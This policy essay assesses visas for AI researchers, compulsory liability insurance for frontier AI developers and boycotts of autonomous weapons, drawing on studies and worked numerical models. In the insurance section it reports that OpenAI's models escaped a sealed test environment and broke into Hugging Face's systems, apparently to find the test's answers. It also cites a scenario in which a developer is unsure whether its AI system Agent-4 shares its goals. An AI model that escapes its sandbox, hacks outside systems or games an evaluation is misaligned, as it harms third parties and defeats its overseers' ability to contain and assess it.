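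The administration's second plan, set out in the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), is to charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual cap, including those for foreign graduates already in the country. Officials expect the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (2026). That equals about 85,000 fees, which is the whole annual quota. Officials therefore seem to expect employers to take every visa even at this price, so the fee would mainly change who gets them. The administration was also considering a $100,000 charge on the scheme that lets foreign students work in the US for up to three years after they graduate.

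Some of these changes may help AI researchers by reducing competition for H-1B visas. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reports that registrations by large IT outsourcing companies fell by 92%. Researchers with outstanding records can apply for the O-1 visa, which has no annual cap, and universities can hire H-1B workers outside the cap. The proposed visas would therefore matter most to young researchers who want to work in industry.

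### Where researchers go when they can't come

Keeping researchers out of the US doesn't stop their research. Britta Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, matched H-1B applications to federal survey data on the foreign operations of American multinationals. The study used two events. In 2004 the annual H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000, which hurt companies that relied on H-1B workers more than others. In 2007 and 2008 so many employers applied that the government held lotteries, and the companies that got fewer visas than they needed were chosen by chance.

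In both comparisons, companies that couldn't get visas hired more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. They hired about 0.4 people abroad for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies hired about 0.9. A lottery is close to a randomised experiment, so this evidence is better than most in immigration research, although it covers only multinationals and mostly ordinary technical jobs. If AI companies behave the same way, they would fill 400 to 900 of the 1,000 posts abroad without the new visas, so the visas would do less good and less harm than you would expect from their number.

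Suspicion can also drive researchers away. From 2018 to 2022 the Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose links to Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked scientists of Chinese descent through the affiliations on their papers and found that departures from the US rose by 75% after the campaign began. The pandemic and China's growing research budgets also encouraged departures, so the campaign doesn't account for the whole increase. In the study's survey of 1,304 scientists, 61% had thought about leaving, though those who were worried were probably more likely to respond.

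Students responded more by not coming to the US than by leaving it. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues estimated in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024) that between 2016 and 2019, science students of Chinese ethnicity became 16% less likely than others to start a doctorate in the US. Those who did start one became only 4% less likely to stay in the country afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries, so China doesn't gain everyone the US loses.

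The best data on AI researchers themselves come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* They began with 675 researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. By 2025, 87 of the 100 were still in the US, ten had gone to China and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share going to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

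Some of the ten have been very influential. Yang Zhilin earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models now compete with American ones. A country that brings in researchers will also train a few future rivals. But for each person who went to China, almost nine stayed and worked for American companies or universities.

So many already stay that even a perfect retention policy could have kept only 13 more of the 100. Easier visas could do more by attracting people who would otherwise never come. In 2022, 38% of top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. This supply may be shrinking. Sheehan and Zhuang report that the American share of top researchers at NeurIPS fell from 59% to 42% between 2019 and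 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11% to 28%. By 2025, half of the conference's presenters had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. Much of this shift probably comes from the growth of Chinese universities and AI companies, which American visa rules can't reverse.

### Does a leader spend its lead on safety?

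Supporters argue that more talent would widen the American lead, and that developers with a wider lead could slow down for safety without falling behind. The talent data give some support to the first claim, but the second is much more doubtful.

It does hold in theory. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no risk), and more safety means slower progress. Their model includes a measure of *enmity*, which is 0 if a team doesn't mind losing to a rival and 1 if it considers losing as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows how far ahead the leader is, the leader chooses a safety level of

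lead ÷ enmity,

up to the maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.3 gives 0.6.

The model assumes that the leader wants as much safety as its lead allows. It also shows that only the lead over the nearest rival matters, and an American developer's nearest rival is usually another American developer. Visas that help every American company would widen the gap with China but leave the gap between those companies roughly unchanged.

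AI companies have sometimes used a lead over competitors to do more safety work. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and released it to the public once competitors' public models were closer. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, when it was well ahead. As competitors caught up, testing got shorter, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some of OpenAI's testers had only days. This fits the argument, though two companies are a small sample and other things changed over the same years.

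But a lead doesn't guarantee restraint. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI. Fortune reported the following May that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share, and OpenAI, still among the leading AI developers, disbanded the team.

The record of countries is no more reassuring. The US was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. When the Soviet Union refused, the US kept building bombs, and its stockpile grew from a few in 1945 to about 170 in 1949. A government with a long lead in AI might also offer an agreement, but it could just as easily decide that the lead is too valuable to give up.

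### Faster progress everywhere

More talent may also bring dangerous AI sooner. A researcher who moves to the US gets better equipment and colleagues, so the move increases the world's total research as well as shifting it between countries. In *The Global Race for Talent* (2025), Marta Prato found that European inventors who moved to the US produced 33% more patents a year afterwards. They also kept working with colleagues at home, so some of what they learned reached their home countries.

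Whether the visas leave more time for safety depends on how much of the extra lead developers spend on it. Suppose the visas speed up American AI research by 2% and slow Chinese research by 1%. After five years, American developers will reach a dangerous level of AI 1.2 months sooner than they otherwise would, and Chinese developers 0.6 months later, so the lead will have grown by 1.8 months. If American developers spend a share *f* of that extra lead on safety before they launch, the time available for safety work changes by

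(1.8 × *f*) − 1.2 months,

which is positive only if *f* is above two-thirds. A month of work just before the launch may be worth more than a month today, because researchers can then study the dangerous system itself. If it is worth twice as much, the break-even share falls to a third.

The 2% and 1% are invented, but the formula shows what people have to believe to support the proposal. Someone who expects one careful American company to be far ahead may well think it would spend more than a third of any extra lead on safety. If several American companies are almost level, expecting them to spend even a third of it that way looks optimistic.

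A wider American lead could reduce risk even if nobody used it to slow down, provided that a Chinese developer that came first would be more reckless than an American one. But Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that American companies were already about six months ahead. With a lead that size, an extra 1.8 months would seldom change who comes first. People who expect a much closer race have more reason to value the visas.

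### Espionage

The most serious proven case involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google who copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding pasted material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted it to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to prosecutors, he also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Better internal security might have caught him much earlier, whatever visa he held.

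Prosecutors have brought at least three similar cases since 2018, all against Apple engineers accused of taking secrets from the company's self-driving car project. One of the engineers, Xiaolang Zhang, pleaded guilty in 2022. The China Initiative led to many more prosecutions but uncovered little espionage. MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases by late 2021, and only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many of the high-profile indictments collapsed.

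The US has no official count of its foreign-born AI workers. If 50,000 of them have access to valuable secrets, which is a guess, these four cases in eight years amount to one a year for every 100,000 workers. The new programme would bring in 5,000 people over five years, and they would work a combined 15,000 years or so by the end of it. At the recorded rate, the expected number of thefts is 0.15. Most spies may never be caught, and if there are ten thefts for every prosecution, the expected number is 1.5.

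Counting thefts can understate the danger, because one stolen copy of a frontier model would do more damage than many stolen chip designs. But a foreign intelligence service doesn't need a new visa programme to steal one. It could hack an AI company from abroad, recruit an American, or recruit one of the 50,000 potential targets who already work in the industry. Adding 5,000 people would increase the number of potential targets by 10%. The US already refuses visas to graduate students and researchers from China whom it links to institutions that support the Chinese military.

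Excluding people has security risks too, because an expert whom the US drives out can help a rival more than many stolen files would. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and left for China in 1955, where he led its missile development.

### Would rivals recruit harder?

The list's author thought the plan would work best if other countries could not respond with their own recruitment drives. Other countries already have such programmes, and American restrictions give them an opportunity to recruit. In July 2023 Canada offered 10,000 work permits to H-1B visa holders in the US and filled the quota within about two days. China introduced a visa for young science and technology graduates in October 2025, less than two weeks after Trump announced the $100,000 fee, although it had planned the visa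 before the announcement.

China's earlier efforts to recruit scientists from abroad had only partial success. Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents Program Been Successful in Recruiting and Nurturing Top-Caliber Scientists?*, found that the program attracted good young scientists but that the very best tended to turn it down. The recruits published more as leaders of their own teams than similar scientists who had stayed abroad, mostly because they had more funding and larger teams. If China responded to easier American visas by offering still more, some AI researchers would probably accept, but it seems that more would choose the US once they could get in.

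### Visas for safety and security researchers

The most promising redesign would reserve the visas for people who work on making AI safe or protecting it from theft. This would remove most of the acceleration, and the benefit would no longer depend on whether companies use their lead well, because the researchers would do the safety work directly.

Even a small programme could matter, because the field is small. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that there were about 600 full-time technical AI safety researchers. If 200 more moved to the US and each became 33% more productive, as Prato's inventors did, the gain would equal 66 extra researchers, or 11% of the field. The gain would be larger if some of them would otherwise have left safety work, and smaller if they could do their research just as well in London.

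The redesign also has weaknesses. Some safety research makes AI more useful as well. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as a safety technique and then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Employers might also call ordinary engineers "safety researchers" to get them visas, so an independent panel should check each candidate's past work. Security staff need stricter screening than other applicants because they have access to the systems a spy would most want to reach.

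A researcher might also take a safety job to get the visa and move to ordinary AI development a few months later. Tying the visa to one employer could prevent this, but it would make it harder to report dangerous practices, because a worker who was fired for doing so might have to leave the country. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Visa holders should instead be free to move between qualifying safety and security jobs, with perhaps a year to find a new one if they lose theirs.

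### The verdict depends on the outcome

| Outcome | Visas for any AI researcher | Visas for safety and security researchers |
|---|---|---|
| American advantage over China | Robustly good with normal security checks, since far more researchers stay than leave | Robustly good, but the effect is small |
| Economic growth | Robustly good | Robustly good, but the effect is negligible |
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | Good if redesigned; unclear if Congress passes it unchanged | Robustly good if visa holders can change employers and security staff get strict screening |

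The evidence on growth is more mixed than the table may suggest. Prato calculates that doubling the H-1B programme would raise long-run growth in both the US and the EU. But *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) compared companies that won H-1B lotteries with companies that lost, and found that an additional visa mostly displaced other workers and had no clear effect on patents. Good AI researchers probably displace fewer people, since they are much scarcer than ordinary programmers. Neither study gives a reason to expect that admitting them would reduce growth.

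Whether the broad programme raises or lowers catastrophic risk depends on how AI development unfolds. The programme looks best in a long race with one careful American developer far ahead. It looks worst in a long race between several American developers who are almost level, because the newcomers would speed up all of them without giving any of them enough of a lead to slow down. If dangerous AI is only two or three years away, most of the newcomers will arrive too late to make much difference. If AI systems take over most AI research, computing power will matter more than people, and the visas will have little effect on risk.

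The government could stop issuing the visas in any year, although it could not take back what visa holders had already learned. Economists could follow AI researchers who won and lost the visa lottery the government already runs, and find out within a year or two where the losers went and what they worked on. National Law Review reports that immigration officials had not released detailed data on the first weighted lottery by the end of July 2026.

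The lottery can't show whether developers use a lead to do more safety work. Companies could provide some evidence by publishing how long they test each model before release. Outsiders could then compare the testing time with how far ahead the company was. If companies reliably tested for longer when they had a bigger lead, the case for admitting every kind of AI researcher would be much stronger. Until there is such evidence, advocates who want to prevent a catastrophe should campaign only for the narrower visa.

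## Would compulsory liability insurance make AI developers more careful?

Making AI developers carry liability insurance would help victims get paid. It would prevent accidents only if insurers could tell a careful developer from a careless one and charge them differently. Insurers mostly can't do this at present, so the effect of requiring insurance would depend mainly on the details of the law.

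The 2025 list proposed that every developer of frontier AI should carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, but its author admitted that supporters had never worked out the minimum. They hadn't settled the deductible (the part of each loss that the developer pays) or the permitted exclusions either. Suppose Congress required at least $10 billion of cover for harm to outsiders from training, testing and released products. We would judge the law by the number of serious accidents that frontier AI causes over the next five years. Without the law, victims could still sue, but they would usually have to prove that the developer had been negligent.

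### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful by making it pay for the damage it causes. Under *strict liability*, it pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. But no company can pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls anyone who can't fully pay for the harm they are liable for *judgment-proof*. A judgment-proof developer has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

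Insurance can solve this problem or make it worse, as a numerical example from Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* shows. The dollar figures here are Shavell's multiplied by 100,000, to suit an AI company. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and a $100 million precaution would cut that chance to 7%. The precaution is well worth taking, because it prevents $300 million of expected damage (3% × $10 billion). Whether the developer takes it depends on how much of that $300 million the developer itself would save.

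| Developer's assets | No insurance | Full cover, premium ignores safety | Full cover, premium tracks safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Saves $60 million, so skips the precaution | Saves nothing, so skips it | Saves $300 million, so takes it |
| $5 billion | Saves $150 million, so takes the precaution | Saves nothing, so skips it | Saves $300 million, so takes it |

Compulsory insurance makes the poorer developer careful if safer developers pay lower premiums, and the richer developer stays as careful as before. If premiums don't depend on safety, the poorer developer is no more careful than before and the richer one becomes careless, which is the moral hazard that worried the reader who gave quick verdicts on the list.

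Premiums don't have to reflect safety perfectly to make a developer more careful. In this example, the developer takes the precaution as long as its premium falls by more than a third of the damage prevented. If the premium falls by less, a deductible can make up the difference. If the premium doesn't depend on safety at all, the developer will still take the precaution if it has to pay the first $3.3 billion of any damage itself. If the premium reflects a fifth of the difference in risk, a deductible of about $1.7 billion is enough.

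The premium can also make a developer less careful, because it uses up money the developer would otherwise stand to lose. Without insurance, a developer with $3.5 billion would find the precaution just worthwhile (3% × $3.5 billion = $105 million). If the law makes it insure the gap between its assets and $10 billion, and the insurer can't observe safety, the premium comes to about $720 million, which leaves the developer with $2.8 billion to lose. The precaution is then worth only $83 million to the developer, so it stops taking it, even though an accident would still bankrupt it.

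But even if premiums don't depend on safety, compulsory insurance can prevent some accidents by making dangerous projects too expensive. A product might earn $500 million but have a 10% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. An uninsured developer with $2 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $200 million and it will release the product. If it had to insure the full $10 billion, the premium would be $1 billion and it would drop the product. So when premiums don't depend on safety, the law's net effect depends on whether the dangerous projects it stops outnumber the projects on which it makes developers careless.

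Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares compulsory insurance with a simpler rule that lets companies do dangerous work only if they own enough to pay for an accident. Insurance is better when insurers can observe how careful a company is, because it doesn't shut out careful companies with few assets. When insurers can't observe this, the asset rule may be better because it doesn't weaken a company's incentive to be careful. Shavell adds that neither rule is much use when a company's victims are its own customers, who can take their business elsewhere if they know the risks. The case for either rule is therefore strongest where AI harms people who never chose to use it.

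### Cars, banks and ransomware

The most direct evidence comes from American drivers, because states made car insurance compulsory at different times. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used data from every state from 1970 to 1998. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. They estimated that each one-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%.

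If both figures are right, the laws should have raised deaths by roughly 5% in the states that adopted them. But a direct comparison showed no clear change. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully to avoid getting caught. That is possible, but the 2% figure itself comes from the effects of these laws, so the lack of a clear change is a reason to doubt that figure.

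Their other main finding supports the case for liability. Some states adopted "no-fault" systems, which limit injured people's right to sue the driver who caused the crash. This raised traffic deaths by about 6%, apparently because people take less care when they have less to pay.

*On the Road Again* examined the minimum cover that 48 states required between 1982 and 2006. A 1% increase in the minimum was associated with about 0.1% more traffic deaths, but only ten states raised theirs, so a few unusual states could account for the result. The paper's review of other research is more useful for designing a law. A study of a Portuguese insurer estimated that a 20% deductible would prevent about 1,500 accidents a year. In Israel, reducing what an accident cost the driver by $100 raised the number of accidents by 10%. Drivers in Quebec had fewer collisions after insurers began to base premiums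 on driving records. So both remedies in the worked example, deductibles and premiums that track safety, seem to reduce accidents among drivers.

Deposit insurance shows what can happen when premiums ignore risk. It repays customers if their bank fails, which prevents panics but also means that customers needn't care how the bank invests their money. Until 1993, American banks and savings institutions paid a flat rate for this insurance, however risky their loans were. More than 1,000 savings institutions failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers about $124 billion. High interest rates and lax supervision also contributed. Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache compared 61 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that those with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have banking crises, especially where legal and regulatory institutions were weak.

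Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI insurance, and it did little to improve security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain why in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. Insurers assessed companies with long questionnaires that didn't measure how well each safeguard was set up. They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security seldom earned a discount. Insurers that wanted closer inspections feared losing customers to rivals that asked fewer questions. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

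Insurers also made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, in case the information came out in court. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a longer study in which Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers may have helped finance ransomware by routinely reimbursing ransoms. Nobody knows how many victims would have paid without insurance. On this evidence, cyber insurance mostly failed to reduce the risk and may have increased it.

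### Can insurers make their customers safer?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do the work of a regulator, and do it well, because they lose money when their customers have accidents. An insurer can inspect a customer, advise it on safety, charge it less for taking precautions, or refuse to cover it.

Insurers have promoted safety in other industries. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings that manufacturers compete to improve. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites the institute as a reason to require AI developers to buy insurance. An auditor hired by a developer has an incentive to please the developer, whereas an insurer has to pay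 for the damage if it misjudges the risk.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubted in 2022 that insurance makes the insured more careful as often as its supporters think. An insurer that pays for safety research can't easily stop its competitors from using the results, and if customers have fewer accidents, competition will eventually force premiums down. An insurer can therefore make good profits from insuring a dangerous industry as long as it can predict the losses.

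Both sides rely mainly on examples, which differ in how easily insurers can learn what precautions work. Fires and car crashes are frequent and visible, and their causes change slowly, so insurers can learn from them. Cyberattacks are harder to learn from because companies often keep them secret and attackers change their methods. For this reason, Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to do reasonably well with self-driving cars but to struggle with chatbots, AI agents and catastrophes.

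### Who insures AI now

A few specialists sell AI cover, mainly to companies that use AI rather than to frontier developers. According to CSIS, the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018 and pays out when a system falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. In January 2026, Testudo began selling cover against lawsuits over generative AI. A newer company, Harbor, plans to monitor its customers' AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Harbor would learn much more about safety from this monitoring than from a questionnaire.

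Most large insurers are instead trying to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. More than 60 applied to do so in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. They include AIG, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley, whose proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG says it has no plans to use its exclusion yet. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) reports that most businesses haven't checked whether they still have cover. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

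Insurers' main problem, as in the worked example, is that they can't see how their customers use AI or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. This is one reason the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, judged in October 2025 that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. Frontier models are especially hard to judge because developers restrict access to the most dangerous ones. The broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this leaves insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

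The developers themselves can buy very little cover. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, so a $10 billion requirement would be more than 30 times the largest reported policy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle claims over pirated books.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models harmed an outside company during a test of their hacking ability. They escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that would settle who should pay. It asked for a full record of what the models had done and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed by August. A law that covered only released products would not have covered this accident.

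No country or American state seems to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, with compensation capped at €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of its draft liability directive in 2022, then withdrew the draft in 2025.

American proposals differ on how liable developers should be. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if a model "acted on its own". According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), OpenAI supports an Illinois bill that would instead shield developers from liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage if they had published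 safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026 while more modest ones became law. An insurance requirement is therefore more likely to pass if developers get something in return, and the obvious request is a cap on liability.

### Disasters too large for an insurer

Insurers can cover thousands of house fires because the fires don't all happen at once, but a flaw in a popular AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers can't afford a single mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

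Nuclear power had a similar problem in the 1950s, and Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators now have to buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

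The shared fund gives each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety, but the cap weakens the incentive to be careful, because an operator saves nothing by preventing damage above $16 billion. An AI version would also have far fewer contributors. If five developers equally shared the cost of a $100 billion disaster, each would owe $20 billion.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wants governments to require liability insurance for AI, as they do for nuclear power. CSIS objects that reactors are few, are in known places and have one regulator, whereas businesses use AI models in millions of different ways. That is a good objection to making every business that uses AI buy insurance, but it is weaker against a law that covers only frontier developers, because there are even fewer of them than reactor operators.

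The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should use smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. For example, a project might have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. If the court adds $10 billion ($100 million ÷ 1%) to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer faces the full expected cost of the catastrophe in advance.

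Weil would combine these punitive damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance, since few developers could pay such a sum. But as Shavell notes, some American courts don't allow insurance against punitive damages. Unless legislators changed that rule for AI, the compulsory insurance couldn't cover the punitive damages in those courts. The plan also can't deal with a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first.

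Cristian Trout, also writing in 2024, would give developers strict but limited liability for catastrophes and near misses, with compulsory insurance like that in the nuclear industry. He expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation. For losses that no private insurer could bear, he suggests the government act as insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. Officials would estimate that risk by surveying experts, using a scoring system that rewards honest answers. They could then set fees despite having few past accidents to learn from, but the fees would be only as accurate as the experts' guesses, and developers would lobby hard to lower them.

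### Would it matter in a race?

The AI Futures Project argues that liability does little to reduce the danger it fears most. In its example, an American company, OpenBrain, uses an AI system, Agent-4, to speed up its research 50-fold, but isn't sure that the system shares the company's goals. A Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain can carry on and risk losing control of Agent-4, or shut it down and lose the lead. A strict liability law for developers passed a year earlier might have prevented some risky releases, but it wouldn't resolve this dilemma.

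For example, suppose OpenBrain is worth $500 billion, a shutdown would cost it $100 billion, and carrying on has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts it. Its own expected loss from the disaster is $50 billion, less than the cost of a shutdown, so it carries on, however much damage everyone else would suffer.

The AI Futures Project accepts two replies to the objection. People who worry mainly about criminals misusing AI can expect courts to survive a disaster and make the developer pay. Others may see liability as a modest improvement within a larger set of policies. Both are reasonable arguments for liability for ordinary accidents and misuse, but neither answers the objection.

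Compulsory insurance improves on liability alone because the developer pays the premium before anything goes wrong. Full cover for a 10% chance of $10 trillion of damage would cost $1 trillion, so OpenBrain would have to stop. But no insurer could sell such a policy, so the requirement would amount to a ban, and a government afraid of losing to China would probably waive it. A private insurer also has no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Only a government could charge for that risk, through a fee like the one Trout proposes.

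### The details that decide the verdict

For the outcome of serious accidents, everything depends on how likely premiums are to ignore safety. Suppose there would otherwise be 100 accidents in five years. If premiums track safety, the law prevents 10 of them, and if they don't, it causes 5 more. With *p* as the chance that premiums ignore safety, the law breaks even when

10 × (1 − *p*) = 5 × *p*, so *p* = 67%.

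Given the history of cyber insurance, a chance from 50% to 90% seems defensible, so the basic version of the law fails the test. But a large deductible would leave developers paying for most accidents themselves. If that reduced the possible harm from 5 extra accidents to 1, the break-even chance would rise to 10 ÷ 11 = 91%, and the law would pass across the whole range. These figures are illustrative, but a single clause can change which class a law belongs to.

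| Design choice | Version that invites harm | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible | Small, so insurers pay for almost every accident | As large as the developer can afford |
| Limit | Low enough that the developer could have paid anyway | Well above what the developer owns |
| Developer's own assets | Don't count, so rich companies have to insure too | Count, so companies insure only the shortfall |
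| Insurers' access to safety data | A questionnaire | Test results, incident records and inspections |
| Activities covered | Released products only | Training, testing and internal use as well |

The third row matters because frontier developers differ enormously in wealth. A start-up might not be able to pay for a $1 billion accident, but Google could pay without help, so requiring Google to insure against such an accident could only reduce its incentive to prevent one.

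Giving insurers access to safety data is the hardest part to get right. Developers will worry about leaks of trade secrets and about handing evidence to people who might sue them. The law could require insurers to keep the data confidential but report every incident to a regulator. This reporting would stop lawyers from keeping the lessons secret, as they sometimes did after cyberattacks. Inspectors would need strict security checks, since a spy could learn a lot from their reports.

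The redesigned law would work best if there were many small accidents, because insurers would quickly learn which precautions prevent them, and worst if the first serious accident were a catastrophe. By the time of such a catastrophe, the law might already have done harm if legislators had capped developers' liability in exchange for the insurance requirement or had treated insurers as a substitute for safety rules. Congress could repeal the requirement fairly easily, but developers would fight to keep a cap.

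Compulsory insurance is therefore good if redesigned, at least for accidents that developers and insurers could pay for. For larger catastrophes, it's unclear whether insurance would do net good or net harm, and advocates shouldn't offer it as an alternative to direct regulation.

Before anyone passes a law, researchers could settle much of the argument cheaply by asking several insurers to quote for imaginary developers that are identical except for their safety practices. If the careful developers got much lower quotes, the case for compulsory insurance would be strong. If the quotes barely differed, legislators should begin with compulsory incident reporting and a minimum level of assets, and return to insurance once insurers know enough to price the risk.

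## Would boycotting autonomous weapons make war safer?

A boycott of autonomous weapons makes war safer if it persuades armed forces to keep people in charge of choosing targets, but does harm if it only shifts the work to suppliers who care less about mistakes. In the best-known cases the work went on, usually with another supplier, so the argument for boycotts rests mostly on their influence over norms and laws.

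An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The list's author suggested several ways to oppose such weapons, and people use "boycott" to mean four quite different ones.

| Who refuses | What they would do | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Refuse to work with a laboratory until it rules out weapons without human control | KAIST, 2018 |
| Companies | Refuse to let armed forces use their AI in such weapons | Google, 2018; Anthropic, 2026 |
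| Consumers and investors | Stop buying from companies that help to make them, or sell the shares | Funds that exclude makers of cluster munitions |
| States | Renounce the weapons, usually by treaty | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008 |

Boycotts of autonomous weapons should be judged by how many civilians armed forces kill unlawfully or by mistake over the next ten years. Without a boycott, armed forces would keep developing the weapons. Activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already had some use in war but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

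Even a boycott that stopped the weapons completely might not save civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who get frightened and want revenge. Nobody has shown this in combat, but the possibility is a reason to object to unreliable weapons rather than to autonomy itself.

### When does restraint hold?

The reader who gave quick verdicts on the 2025 list objected that a boycott is an "unstable equilibrium". A simple game between two rival states, A and B, shows what this could mean. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

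| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A builds** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both states do best if neither builds the weapons, but a state that holds back alone does worst. If *p* is the chance that B holds back, A should do the same only if

10 × *p* > (8 × *p*) + 4 × (1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above two-thirds. Mutual restraint can therefore survive mild suspicion. But if a rumour of a secret programme cuts A's confidence from 70% to 60%, A starts building, and B then has every reason to follow.

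Stigma can make restraint easier to sustain. If world opinion lowers a state's payoff from building while its rival holds back by 2 units, from 8 to 6, the confidence it needs that its rival will hold back falls from 67% to 50%. But if building alone were worth 12 instead of 8, each state would build regardless of what it expected the other to do, and only a penalty of more than 2 units could change that.

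Some kinds of restraint benefit a country even if its rival doesn't reciprocate. For example, a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by mistake endangers its owner as much as anyone. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, although the two countries agreed on little else about military AI.

### Researchers and the KAIST boycott

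In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. That April, more than 50 researchers from some 30 countries announced they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them. They wanted its president to promise that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. He gave that promise almost at once, and they called off the boycott within days.

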